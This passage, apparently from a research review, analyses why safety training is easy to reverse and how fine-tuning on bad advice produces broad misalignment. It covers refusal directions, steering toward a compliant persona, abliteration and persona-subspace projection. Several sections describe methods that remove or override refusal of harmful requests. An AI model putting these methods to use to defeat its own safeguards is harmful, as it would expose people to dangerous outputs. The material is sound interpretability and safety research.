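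Suppose that a model behaves well 95% of the time and that its misaligned replies have a concentration of 0.1. If its aligned replies are nearly uniform, with a concentration of 0.8, the force is

−0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.755.

If they are more varied, with a concentration of 0.2, it is

−0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.185.

The pull on the uniform refusals is about four times as strong. Real safety training often resembles the uniform case, since aligned models tend to begin almost every refusal with the same few words.

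The speed of the decline also depends on a(1 − a), which is only 0.0475 when 95% of replies are aligned. In the uniform case, the product of this factor and the force is then −0.036. When half the replies are aligned, the force has weakened to −0.35 but the factor has risen to 0.25, so the product is −0.088 and the decline is more than twice as fast. This agrees with the six-step experiment by Qi and colleagues, where most of the damage came between the second and fourth steps. A very high rate of aligned replies therefore slows the first steps, which complicates the prediction that more strongly aligned models revert faster.

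A model can lose its alignment quickly without returning to its pretrained behaviour, because the rebound force, despite its name, is defined without reference to the pretrained model. If the training data favoured neither kind of reply and the concentrations stayed fixed, the share of aligned replies would stop falling where a · C₊ = (1 − a) · C₋. It would stop at 11% in the uniform case and 33% in the varied one, whatever the base model did before alignment.

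### Experiments on reversal

The kernel and the conditional distributions are too large to measure in a full-sized model, so Huang and colleagues tested whether models behave as the formula predicts. They used the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, and first trained them briefly on Alpaca to follow instructions. In the safety experiment, they trained Llama and Gemma on safe answers to harmful requests and then on unsafe answers. In the misalignment experiment, they trained all three models on harmful or incorrect advice and then on correct advice, and tested them on the 44 prompts that Wang and colleagues had used. Each stage used 8,192 examples.

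Both effects reversed quickly. Behaviour returned to its starting level no matter how long the first stage had lasted, and a few steps of training on correct advice removed most of the misalignment.

The misalignment result is also a problem for the erosion account. These models had received only light training in following instructions, so they started close to pretrained behaviour. Harmful advice moved them away from that starting point and correct advice brought them back, so they were closer to pretrained behaviour after repair than when they were misaligned. Unlike the test with web applications, this one did not format its questions to resemble insecure code. A defender of the erosion account could still argue that Alpaca had already taught the models some alignment.

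But fast reversal is weak evidence for a rebound force, because data that directly oppose the first stage could reverse it through the driving force alone. Huang and colleagues ran a better test by varying how uniform the refusals were. They trained models on HEx-PHI's harmful requests with four kinds of reply: one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, refusals written by another model, and those same model-written refusals reworded in ten styles, from poetic to technical. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful answers or on Alpaca, which has little to do with safety and so should produce only a weak driving force.

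With both kinds of data, safety declined faster from the same level when the refusals had been more uniform, as the formula predicts. But uniformity may not be the only cause, because the stock refusals are also single sentences, while the written ones are probably longer and give reasons.

### Faster relearning after reversal

Huang and colleagues then added a third stage that repeated the first kind of training, starting from a point in the second stage where behaviour had returned to within 0.5 percentage points of its original level for safety and 3 points for misalignment. Models with a longer first stage relearned faster, whether the training taught safe answers, harmful advice, or positive or negative film reviews. A model that has been misaligned and repaired can therefore become misaligned again with less training.

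To look for a lasting trace, the researchers measured how much probability the reversed models assigned to the text from the first stage. The table shows the average log-probability per token in Gemma-2-2B over three runs.

| Steps in the first stage | Safe answers | Harmful advice | Positive film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −1.380 | −2.326 | −2.990 |
| 128 | −1.148 | −2.164 | −2.882 |
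| 256 | −1.106 | −2.188 | −2.875 |
| 512 | −1.072 | −2.100 | −2.869 |
| 1,024 | −1.044 | −2.143 | −2.863 |

After 1,024 steps of safe training and then a full reversal of behaviour, each token of the safe answers was still about 40% more probable than in the starting model, assuming the log-probabilities use natural logarithms. Elasticity alone does not explain why this remaining increase grows with the length of the safe training.

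The largest jump, between the starting model and 128 steps, is hard to interpret because the reversed models had also been through the second stage, which covered similar subjects and could have made the text more probable by itself. The rise from 128 to 1,024 steps is better evidence. This rise is steady for safe answers and film reviews but irregular for harmful advice, so the trace of misalignment is less certain than that of safety training.

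The formula gives one reason why such a trace would speed up relearning. Fine-tuning can change how often a model refuses while leaving much of the way it refuses intact. Suppose that two models each refuse 20% of harmful requests, but the first uses a particular sentence from its old safety training in 5% of its refusals and the second uses it in 80%. If developers train both on that sentence again, the driving force in the identity-kernel case is 0.05 for the first model and 0.8 for the second.

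A behaviour that is easy to remove can therefore still leave a trace, so the effort needed to remove it is a poor measure of how completely it has gone. But the trace is not evidence of deep values, since training on film reviews leaves one too. The third stage also used the same kind of data as the first, so models may have relearned faster simply because the wording and subjects were familiar. A stronger test would reteach the same behaviour with different examples in a different style.

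### Speed and breadth

The formula explains the speed of these changes better than their breadth. Training on car advice can alter answers about world government only if the kernel links the two subjects. An identity kernel has no such links, so narrow training would have narrow effects. Real models evidently do have these links, but Huang and colleagues did not measure where they are strong or what creates them.

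Giordani's shared alignment direction would create links of this kind, and so would a persona feature that is active on many subjects. The formula is compatible with both, so we can't use it to choose between the erosion and persona accounts. It also doesn't explain why insecure code has a much weaker effect when the user asks for it for teaching. The user's stated purpose would have to change the links or the model's predictions, and the formula doesn't specify how.

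## A refusal direction and a persona direction that acts on it

One possible link between subjects is a direction in activation space that many behaviours depend on. Researchers have studied refusal in terms of such directions since at least 2023. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that a second direction, related to the character the model plays, can switch refusal off.

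### Finding and testing a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. Researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, record its states at the same layer and token position, average the states within each set and subtract one average from the other. For refusal, this gives

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless.

Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as topic, and leaves the differences between the sets. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, then h · r̂ measures how much of the direction a state h contains.

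To test whether the direction is necessary for a behaviour, researchers remove it by replacing the state h with h − (h · r̂) r̂ and check whether the behaviour stops. To test whether it is sufficient, they add it where the behaviour would not normally occur and check whether the behaviour appears. In a two-dimensional example with r̂ = (1, 0), removing the direction turns the state (3, 2) into (0, 2), and adding three units of it turns (0, 2) into (3, 2). The second number, which might encode the topic, stays the same.

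Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran both tests on 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal hardly changed scores in general knowledge and mathematics. It lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family, perhaps because many of the questions touch on misinformation and stereotypes. The models' chat personality seemed unchanged in preliminary checks. Arditi and colleagues left open whether the direction represents refusal or something like harm or danger.

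### Several directions with a shared core

Later work found more structure in refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These included refusals of requests that were harmful, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or written as if the model had a body.

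They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect, raising refusals to at least 92% on requests the model should refuse and at least 93% on harmless ones. The refusals differed mainly in wording. One direction made the model stress that it was not human, while another produced short expressions of confusion. Differences in strength would be hard to see because the refusal rates were so close to the maximum. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests hardly changed the refusal rate.

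In Gemma, removing any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of refusals, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal stopped 81%. The mixed direction also worked best in Llama 3 (70%) and Qwen (87%), although one of the separate directions reached 74% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, and a longer list of features specific to one style or subject. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) likewise treats refusal as a group of closely related directions. The single refusal direction is probably an average that captures much of the shared core.

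### Steering towards a compliant persona

Zhong and Li looked for a direction other than the refusal direction that could control refusal. They computed a "compliant" persona direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by subtracting each model's average internal state when told to be evasive from its average when told to be fully forthcoming. They then added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

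They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock refusal phrase. They counted any other reply as a bypass if a classifier judged it harmful, and as degenerate if not.

| Intervention | Llama: refusal / bypass / degenerate | Qwen: refusal / bypass / degenerate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% / 1.0% / 1.6% | 69.0% / 5.1% / 25.9% |
| Persona direction added at layer 20 | 1.6% / 42.2% / 56.2% | 31.9% / 30.0% / 38.0% |
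| Same, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% / 1.6% / 1.6% | 67.1% / 6.4% / 26.5% |
| Same, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% / 10.2% / 3.8% | 75.7% / 12.8% / 11.5% |
| Same, but random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% / 44.4% / 54.0% | 32.3% / 30.4% / 37.4% |

Steering almost abolished refusal in Llama. The effect in Qwen was weaker, since its refusals fell by about half from a lower starting point.

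More than half of Llama's steered replies were degenerate, which Zhong and Li describe as typically incoherent or off topic, so most of the lost refusals did not become harmful answers. The label must cover other replies too, because it applied to a quarter of Qwen's replies before any steering. Some of those may have been refusals that used phrases missing from the list. All the steered models' replies to 50 harmless questions remained coherent, so the steering did not make the models incoherent in general.

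### Where the persona direction acts

Zhong and Li conclude that the persona direction acts late in the network, on the expression of a refusal that the model has already computed. When they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, Llama still refused only 2.6% of requests. Refusals rose to 42.8% when they added it at layer 22 instead, and to 65.5% when they added it at layers 22 and 24.

The result of the early addition is hard to interpret. One safety classifier flagged 98.1% of the replies, but a judge that looked for harmful details gave them an average score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. The model may have been producing empty or broken text instead of complying. Zhong and Li themselves suspect a separate kind of failure.

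The near-complete recovery at layer 20 is also less informative than it looks, because the researchers added the persona direction at that layer. Removing it there largely undoes the steering before later layers can respond. Removal at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because it came before the addition. The fair comparison is at layer 22, where removing the persona direction raised refusals to 85.9% and removing a random direction left them at 1.6%. At layer 24, removing the persona direction raised refusals to only 49.8%, presumably because intermediate layers had already acted on the added component. The range of layers where removal works may therefore depend partly on where the researchers added the direction.

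Other evidence does suggest that Llama-3.1-8B computes its refusal decision earlier. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped internal states between matched requests that differed in harmfulness. Removing the harmful content this way at layers 8 to 14 reduced the model's tendency to refuse, but doing so at layer 16 had no consistent effect. An early decision that a later component can override would fit both studies.

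However, Zhong and Li removed the persona direction only from models they were also steering with it. They showed that adding the direction is enough to suppress refusal, but did not test whether it is necessary when a model stops refusing for some other reason. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) comes closer to such a test, using role-play prompts on Falcon-Mamba, a non-transformer model. Suppressing the role-play direction alone did not restore refusals. Suppressing it while strengthening the refusal direction worked much better.

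### How separate the two directions are

The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the two directions are nearly at right angles. Zhong and Li therefore argue that the persona direction can't work by simply cancelling the refusal direction.

How much adding a persona vector weakens refusal depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them. Adding a vector of length 10 at a cosine of −0.18 to the refusal direction subtracts 1.8 units from the refusal component. This would nearly erase a component of 2 but hardly affect one of 20. A small cosine is also weak evidence that two directions reflect separate mechanisms, as *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) notes about other steering directions.

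Zhong and Li compared their cosines with those of random directions, whose cosines were below 0.05 in magnitude. A stricter comparison would use random directions that vary as the model's real states do. Reblitz-Richardson found that, at a template token just before the reply, the states of four models vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions often overlap, and the 95th percentile of their cosines was 0.51 in Llama and 0.42 in Qwen. Cosines of −0.18 and −0.28 would therefore not stand out.

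Another problem is that Zhong and Li obtained the persona direction using instructions for the evasive character, some of which told the model outright to refuse. The direction may therefore represent willingness to answer as much as a character, which would make its effect on refusal less surprising.

An earlier experiment, in *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem. It steered Llama 2 13B's impression of the user with statements about the user's character. Steering away from the impression of a selfish user raised the model's answer rate on disguised harmful requests from 39% to 52%, while steering directly against refusal raised it to only about 42%. But some of these user directions were close to the refusal direction, with cosines up to 0.88, so they were not clearly a separate way to control whether the model answers.

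### One control for both findings

If a character-level variable decides whether a model expresses a refusal, it could explain why safety training is easy to remove and why narrow fine-tuning spreads widely. Suppose that a model's tendency towards behaviour i is s_i = u_i · h, where u_i is the direction on which that behaviour depends. Moving the state by an amount δ along a persona direction p changes the tendency by

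Δs_i = δ (u_i · p).

Changing a single number, δ, then changes every behaviour for which u_i · p is not zero. The change is easy to make because it involves only one direction, and its effects are broad because many behaviours depend on that direction. If refusal and malice both depend on it, one small change could remove refusals and also alter answers about dinner guests. There is a hint of such a connection in Giordani's data, where the direction of change that insecure code shares most strongly with harmful chat answers is also the one most opposed to refusals of harmful requests.

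Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for a character-level control in *The Assistant Axis*, which studies three models with 27 to 70 billion weights. They calculated the axis by subtracting a model's average state when playing many different roles from its average state as an ordinary assistant. Moving a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more willing to claim another identity. Moving it towards that end reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign it a harmful character. In two of the models, keeping the component along the axis from falling below a typical level reduced such answers by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on capability tests. Base models seem to have a version of the axis too, since steering them along it made them describe themselves as helpful professionals, such as therapists and consultants.

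But a model's position on this axis does not determine which character it plays. Prompts to play an angel and a demon moved a model about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Zhong and Li's compliant direction is nearly at right angles to the assistant axis, with cosines of 0.10 and 0.13, so the two studies found different directions.

Removing the refusal direction may also change other behaviour. When Reblitz-Richardson removed it from Llama-3.1-8B, the model's accuracy on 48 moral judgements fell from 75% to 60%. Removing random directions left it at about 75%. In OLMo-3-7B, removing the refusal direction lowered accuracy only from 75% to 73%.

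*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared two models with "uncensored" versions from which another developer had removed the refusal direction. The models predicted whether shares on the Warsaw stock exchange would rise or fall, and none of them refused the task. The uncensored versions predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma 4 and 7.4 for Qwen3. Their stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. However, optimism about shares is very different from malice. The comparison also lacked a version with an unrelated direction removed, so the shift could have come from any edit to the weights rather than from removing the refusal direction in particular.

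### Compliance without malice

The argument for a single control requires the same direction to affect both refusals and malice. Zhong and Li steered towards a compliant persona, whereas the feature that Wang and colleagues linked most closely to emergent misalignment was a "toxic persona". Compliance alone gives an assistant no reason to suggest a bank robbery to a user who asks how to make money quickly. Zhong and Li checked the steered models' answers to harmless questions only for coherence and needless refusals. They also computed an "evil" direction and measured how hostile it made replies, but did not test its effect on refusal.

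A direction can remove refusals without making the ordinary assistant malicious. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks and trained a probe to predict its preferences. Steering with the probe's direction overrode refusals of harmful requests. It also appeared to make the model more evil when it was prompted to play an evil character, but not measurably so when it was acting as the ordinary assistant. The simple formula with fixed u_i therefore omits that a direction's effect can depend on which character is already active.

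### Steering and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, unlike steering, may move a model's states along many directions, by different amounts for different prompts. Zhong and Li did not measure whether fine-tuning moves a model along their persona direction. They computed that direction at the last token of the template, where Cao and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning weakened the harmfulness signal. Part of that change could be movement towards compliance, but Cao and colleagues measured only harmfulness and request length. Zhong and Li's two models are also small, with 7 and 8 billion weights.

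In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. They then steered it with an honesty direction computed before the fine-tuning. The rate fell to between 21% and 24%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test rose above the original model's. The old direction still worked after fine-tuning, but fully reversing the misalignment would have taken more than this one direction. Nadaf instead blocked a persona subspace during fine-tuning, which tests more directly whether training relies on such directions.

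A direction can reliably control a behaviour without being where the model stores it, just as a phone's language setting controls which text appears but doesn't contain the translations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes a related mathematical argument. Steering by a small amount α along a vector v changes the scores of possible next tokens by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive those scores are to the model's state. If Jv₀ = 0 for another vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have about the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which direction the model uses.

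They also computed a sentiment direction for Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. The two directions had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet steering with either gave similar sentiment scores. Likewise, the compliant direction might be one of many that can override refusal, and fine-tuning might remove refusals without using any of them.

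## Blocking a persona subspace during and after fine-tuning

Steering experiments do not show whether fine-tuning itself relies on the directions they identify. To test this, Nadaf, an independent researcher, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while blocking a persona subspace, a small set of directions that reflect the kind of writer the model attributes a text to.

Wang and colleagues chose their persona features by comparing GPT-4o before and after it became misaligned. Nadaf computed the subspace from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, so the misaligned models could not affect it.

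### Reading one text as the words of two speakers

The method uses 12 requests in each of four fields: medicine, finance, sport and code. The model first wrote a reply to each request under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then ran the model over that reply twice, once with an instruction describing the writer as someone who gives dangerously reckless guidance and once with an instruction describing someone who gives carefully cautious guidance. The reply's tokens were identical in both passes, so any difference between the model's internal states at those tokens comes from the instruction.

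For each request and layer, Nadaf subtracted the average state in one pass from the average in the other. With 12 requests and 24 middle layers, this gave 288 vectors per field. Nadaf then kept the four directions that best capture each field's vectors. These directions span a subspace of the 5,120-dimensional residual stream.

If the columns of U_a and U_b are the directions for two fields, their overlap is

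Ω = (1/4) · ‖U_aᵀ U_b‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 if the two subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The average over the six pairs of fields was 0.513. Two random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5120, or about 0.00078, so the fields overlap 657 times as much as chance would predict.

Chance is too lenient a baseline for that ratio, just as random directions were for Zhong and Li's cosines. When Nadaf repeated the procedure with instructions about the topic of the text, the overlap was 0.455, or about 580 times chance. With instructions about style, such as formal or casual, it was 0.801. It is more useful to pool the four fields into one eight-dimensional core for each kind of instruction and compare the cores. The persona core overlapped the style core by 0.182 and the topic core by 0.097, so it is mostly distinct from both.

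Drake and Eberstadt found less overlap between fields when they took persona directions from models that were already misaligned. After they corrected for how unevenly states vary, the cosine was 0.27 between code and medicine and at most 0.12 for any other pair of fields. The correction reduced the cosine between finance and sport from 0.57 to 0.04. Nadaf's overlaps lack this correction, so they may overstate how much the fields share.

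### Removing and adding the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf computed the subspace separately at layers 18, 24 and 30. If the columns of Q are its directions at one layer, replacing each state h with

h − QQᵀh

removes the whole subspace, just as researchers remove a single refusal direction. Nadaf did this at every token while fine-tuning the model on risky financial advice, then switched the projection off before testing. The rates below are for 83 questions and exclude answers close to the training field.

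| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout training | 0.0% | 27.7% with ordinary training, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Add its leading direction to the untouched model | up to 45.4% | 0.0% when adding a random direction |
| Remove the subspace only while a misaligned model writes its answers | 17.7% | 27.9% with no change, 28.2% when removing a random subspace |
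| Remove the subspace from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with no filter |

The zero in the first row covers 2,100 answers from three training runs. After a second pass through the data, the rate was 0.02%, compared with 25.3% for ordinary training. It was again zero when the training data was bad advice about extreme sports. The subspace partly overlaps the assistant axis that Lu and colleagues described, but removing only the part at right angles to that axis also gave a rate of 0.0%.

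Adding more of the leading direction gradually increased misalignment. The rate was 5.6% when the added vector was 20% as long as a typical state, 19.8% at 25% and 45.4% at 30%, and nearly all answers at these three lengths were coherent. At 50%, fewer than one answer in twenty was coherent.

Removing the subspace at generation time eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. This may be because fine-tuning relies on the subspace to make a model misaligned, but the finished model can also express the misalignment in other ways. Alternatively, removing the subspace may be less effective when the model was not trained with it removed.

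The random controls are weak because a few random directions out of 5,120 carry very little of a model's state. Removing them should change little, regardless of what the persona subspace does. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment lacks a control subspace that the model uses as heavily as the persona subspace.

### Whether the model learned the bad advice

The projection also eliminated the behaviour the training was meant to teach. The model gave in-character bad advice in its training field 90.2% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, but never after fine-tuning with the subspace removed. Nadaf had decided in advance that this rate should fall by no more than five percentage points.

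This greatly weakens the case that the subspace makes a narrow lesson spread, because a model that never learned the lesson would also score zero on unrelated questions. One possibility is that reckless financial advice is itself an expression of the persona, so the model can't learn one without the other. Another is that the projection prevents the model from learning to play any bad character. A third is that the model did learn to give bad advice, but only in a form that works while the projection is on, and none of the reported conditions tested the trained model with the projection on. The results are also harder to interpret because narrow bad advice and broad misalignment are measured with the same alignment score, at different thresholds, so anything that raises alignment scores across the board will lower both figures.

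Nadaf reports a result from Drake and Eberstadt that makes the first explanation less worrying. They removed a persona direction throughout LoRA training on insecure code. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction lowered it only to 4.4%, and the model kept the narrow coding skill. A model can therefore learn the narrow lesson with less broad misalignment, at least when it was not very misaligned to begin with.

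Pushing a model away from the persona during fine-tuning can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed amount of a persona direction from the activations during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.2% to 28.4% in a 32-billion-parameter model, while subtracting random directions did not increase it. They suggest that training compensates by moving the model further along the persona direction. Projecting the direction out makes this harder, because it resets the component to zero on every forward pass, however large training makes it.

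Nadaf's experiments also come from a single author and use a single model. They did not reproduce the contrast that first suggested a persona, in which training on insecure code caused more misalignment than training on the same code with a teaching purpose. If anything, misalignment was higher with the teaching purpose, at 4.5% to 8.0% of answers across separate runs, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% without it.

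A finer measure did favour the persona account. For each of a set of questions, Nadaf took one misaligned and one aligned answer and calculated the margin

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer).

The gradient of M shows how the first training step should affect it. Insecure code raised the margin more than the teaching version for 69% of 75 prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets shared. A first step on harmless chat raised the margin more than either. Most of this early increase is therefore unrelated to bad intent.

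### Blocking changes to the weights

The filter on weight gradients kept updates to the matrices that write directly into the residual stream from writing along the persona directions, but misalignment was as common as without the filter. A likely reason is that later layers transform what earlier layers write, so an update can increase the persona component indirectly. The filter also left the subspace available, so the model could still learn to use it in new situations.

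The opposite filter, which kept only the part of each update along the persona directions, produced 11.5% misalignment. Weight updates that write directly to the subspace therefore play some part in misalignment, but most of the effect does not depend on them.

Nadaf then tried three edits to finished weights and concluded that all of them leave the disposition in place. Only one of these edits was made to models that were already misaligned, so the evidence is narrower than the conclusion suggests. That edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three published models. The component was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it did not selectively reduce misalignment.

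The other two edits changed the original model. In one, Nadaf took a direction linked to misalignment, subtracted what it shared with the ability to write bad characters, and removed the rest from the model. The edit did not reduce the margin for misaligned answers any more than it reduced that ability. In the other, Nadaf stopped six matrices from writing to the persona subspace and then added the persona direction to the activations. Misalignment reappeared at the same dose as before the edit. This was almost to be expected, because the addition bypasses the edited matrices and the later layers can still respond to it.

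Nadaf found a different set of weight directions that mattered more, an eight-dimensional "write core" common to the weight changes of the three published models. In a new harmful fine-tune, this core held 17% of the change in the relevant matrices, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Preventing changes within the core reduced misalignment only from 22.6% to 20.9%. But this constraint also greatly reduced the model's preference for playing a capable villain on request over refusing, while a random constraint did not.

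### Curvature and the alignment-collapse theorem

Nadaf also asked how sensitive the original model is to changes within the write core. Suppose that the weights move a distance ε along some direction. The KL divergence between the old and new predictions then grows as

L(ε) ≈ c · ε^β.

The exponent β was 2.001 in the write core and 2.002 in a random one, both close to the ordinary value of 2. A larger exponent would have meant that the direction is flat near the starting point, so fine-tuning could move some way along it with almost no effect on other predictions. That might have explained why misalignment is so easy to produce.

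The write core is unusually stiff rather than flat. Its total curvature is 6.9 times that of a random core, with most of it in a few directions. Small moves along these directions therefore change the model's predictions a lot, which fits the finding that modest training can have large effects. But the write core comes from fine-tuned models, and training tends to move weights in directions that affect the output. A core built from harmless fine-tunes might be just as stiff, but Nadaf did not test this.

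Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, also link fragility to curvature, but they study lost safety behaviour. They measure the damage from a weight change Δ by how much less probable it makes safe replies. Near the aligned model, the damage is approximately

½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction of change. If F has only a few large eigenvalues, almost all the damage comes from movement in a few sensitive directions.

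Fine-tuning on harmless data might at first avoid these directions. Its gradient g changes as the weights move, however. After training time t, the weights have moved by

Δ(t) = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + …,

where H describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg may have one. Let γ be a lower bound on the size of that component, weighted by sensitivity. The weighted movement in the sensitive directions is then at least about γt²/2, and the damage at least about

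½ · (γt²/2)² = γ²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. Springer and colleagues conclude that damage to alignment is structurally inevitable under these conditions.

The theorem assumes that γ is positive but does not show that ordinary fine-tuning makes it so. It also assumes that the starting model is already optimal for the safety skill in question, although according to the paper a weaker assumption would be enough. The result covers only some initial period of training. If the first gradient has a small component ε along the sensitive directions, the bound is not positive until t exceeds roughly 2ε/γ.

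Springer and colleagues' experiments confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. They did not check the fourth-power growth or measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding. Fine-tuning did not always make replies more harmful. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B's replies to harmful requests scored 1.11 before LoRA training on mathematics problems and 1.10 after.

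They also calculated how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored similarly to openly harmful data. With LoRA, which Nadaf used throughout, the scores did not track harmfulness, even though the financial data raised Llama's harmfulness to 4.71.

The two papers describe different sets of weight directions. The sensitive subspace of Springer and colleagues contains those that most affect the probability of safe replies. Nadaf's write core contains those along which harmful fine-tuning moved three models, and Nadaf measured its curvature using predictions on a set of reference texts. The persona subspace, which prevented misalignment when blocked, is a set of activation directions, and Nadaf did not measure its overlap with the write core. All three could be aspects of one structure, but high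 curvature alone can't show that, because many unrelated parts of a network may have it.

The exponents of 2 and 4 are consistent. The effect grows with the square of distance, and distance grows with the square of training time, so the effect grows with the fourth power of time, as in the theorem. But the theorem may not apply to emergent misalignment, because it concerns data whose first gradient avoids the sensitive directions, and training on bad advice may affect those directions from the start. Springer and colleagues note that damage then grows with the square of training time.

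### Shared attention heads

If fine-tuning on different kinds of bad advice uses one existing structure in a model, it should change the model in similar ways. Nadaf found that fine-tuning had shifted activations in nearly the same direction in the three published models, which were trained on medical, financial and sports advice. The similarity score was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random weight changes.

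Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on the same three kinds of advice. Each attention module in the model contains several heads that work in parallel, and Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from each misaligned model into the original. They ranked 368 heads by how far this moved the original towards misalignment, measured along a direction at layer 23.

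Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Even one shared head would be very unlikely if each top five were drawn at random, but some heads probably have a strong influence at that layer after any fine-tuning. A better baseline would be the top five heads of a harmlessly fine-tuned model, ranked in the same way.

Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model reduced misalignment:

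| Training data | Misaligned model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads in the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another and recovered, on average, 59% to 119% of the heads' usual effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

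This is causal evidence for shared components, but it comes from one base model, one training run per dataset and only nine test prompts. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning changed those heads, since their outputs depend on everything earlier in the network. The word "circuit" is too strong for these results, because some misalignment remained in every model and Haseeb and Tahir did not trace how the heads work together.

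A shared structure also suggests that bad advice in several fields should do more damage than the same amount in one, because an assistant that is careless about only one subject would no longer fit the data. When Nadaf tested this with a fixed amount of bad data, data from four fields led to 26.9% misaligned answers, against an average of 15.4% for single fields, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Joint training also made misaligned answers more probable than merging four separately trained adapters did, but this result reversed when Nadaf subtracted the change for aligned answers. The prediction therefore remains unsettled.

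### Breadth without a larger change

When Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning moved the model's internal states roughly twice as far. Within LoRA, misalignment fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. This suggests that misalignment does not spread widely simply because training changes more of the model.

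They propose that a tightly restricted update fits the data by strengthening an existing persona, while a less restricted one can learn just the coding task. This doesn't always hold, since smaller Qwen models showed little misalignment at any rank, and bad medical advice made the 32B model misaligned in more than a fifth of answers with either method. Even so, the amount of change poorly predicted how widely misalignment spread.

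The same experiment also compared insecure code with secure code, which Giordani's test of the erosion account did not do. Fine-tuning on either kind of code moved the aligned model back towards the base model by similar amounts, whether Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA or full fine-tuning. Only LoRA on insecure code produced clear broad misalignment, so in this model a general drift towards the base model was not enough to cause it.

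It is less certain that pretraining built the persona structure. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already been through alignment training, and that training may have created or sharpened it. But Drake and Eberstadt could distinguish misaligned from aligned answers in the base model's activations with an AUROC of about 0.89, so at least some of the structure seems to predate alignment training.

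If so, the links between subjects that the persona account relies on partly existed before fine-tuning. The misalignment would then be broad because of what the model learned in pretraining rather than how much fine-tuning changed it, which would remove the main reason for treating broad misalignment as deep.

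## Refusal tests and open-ended questions measure different things

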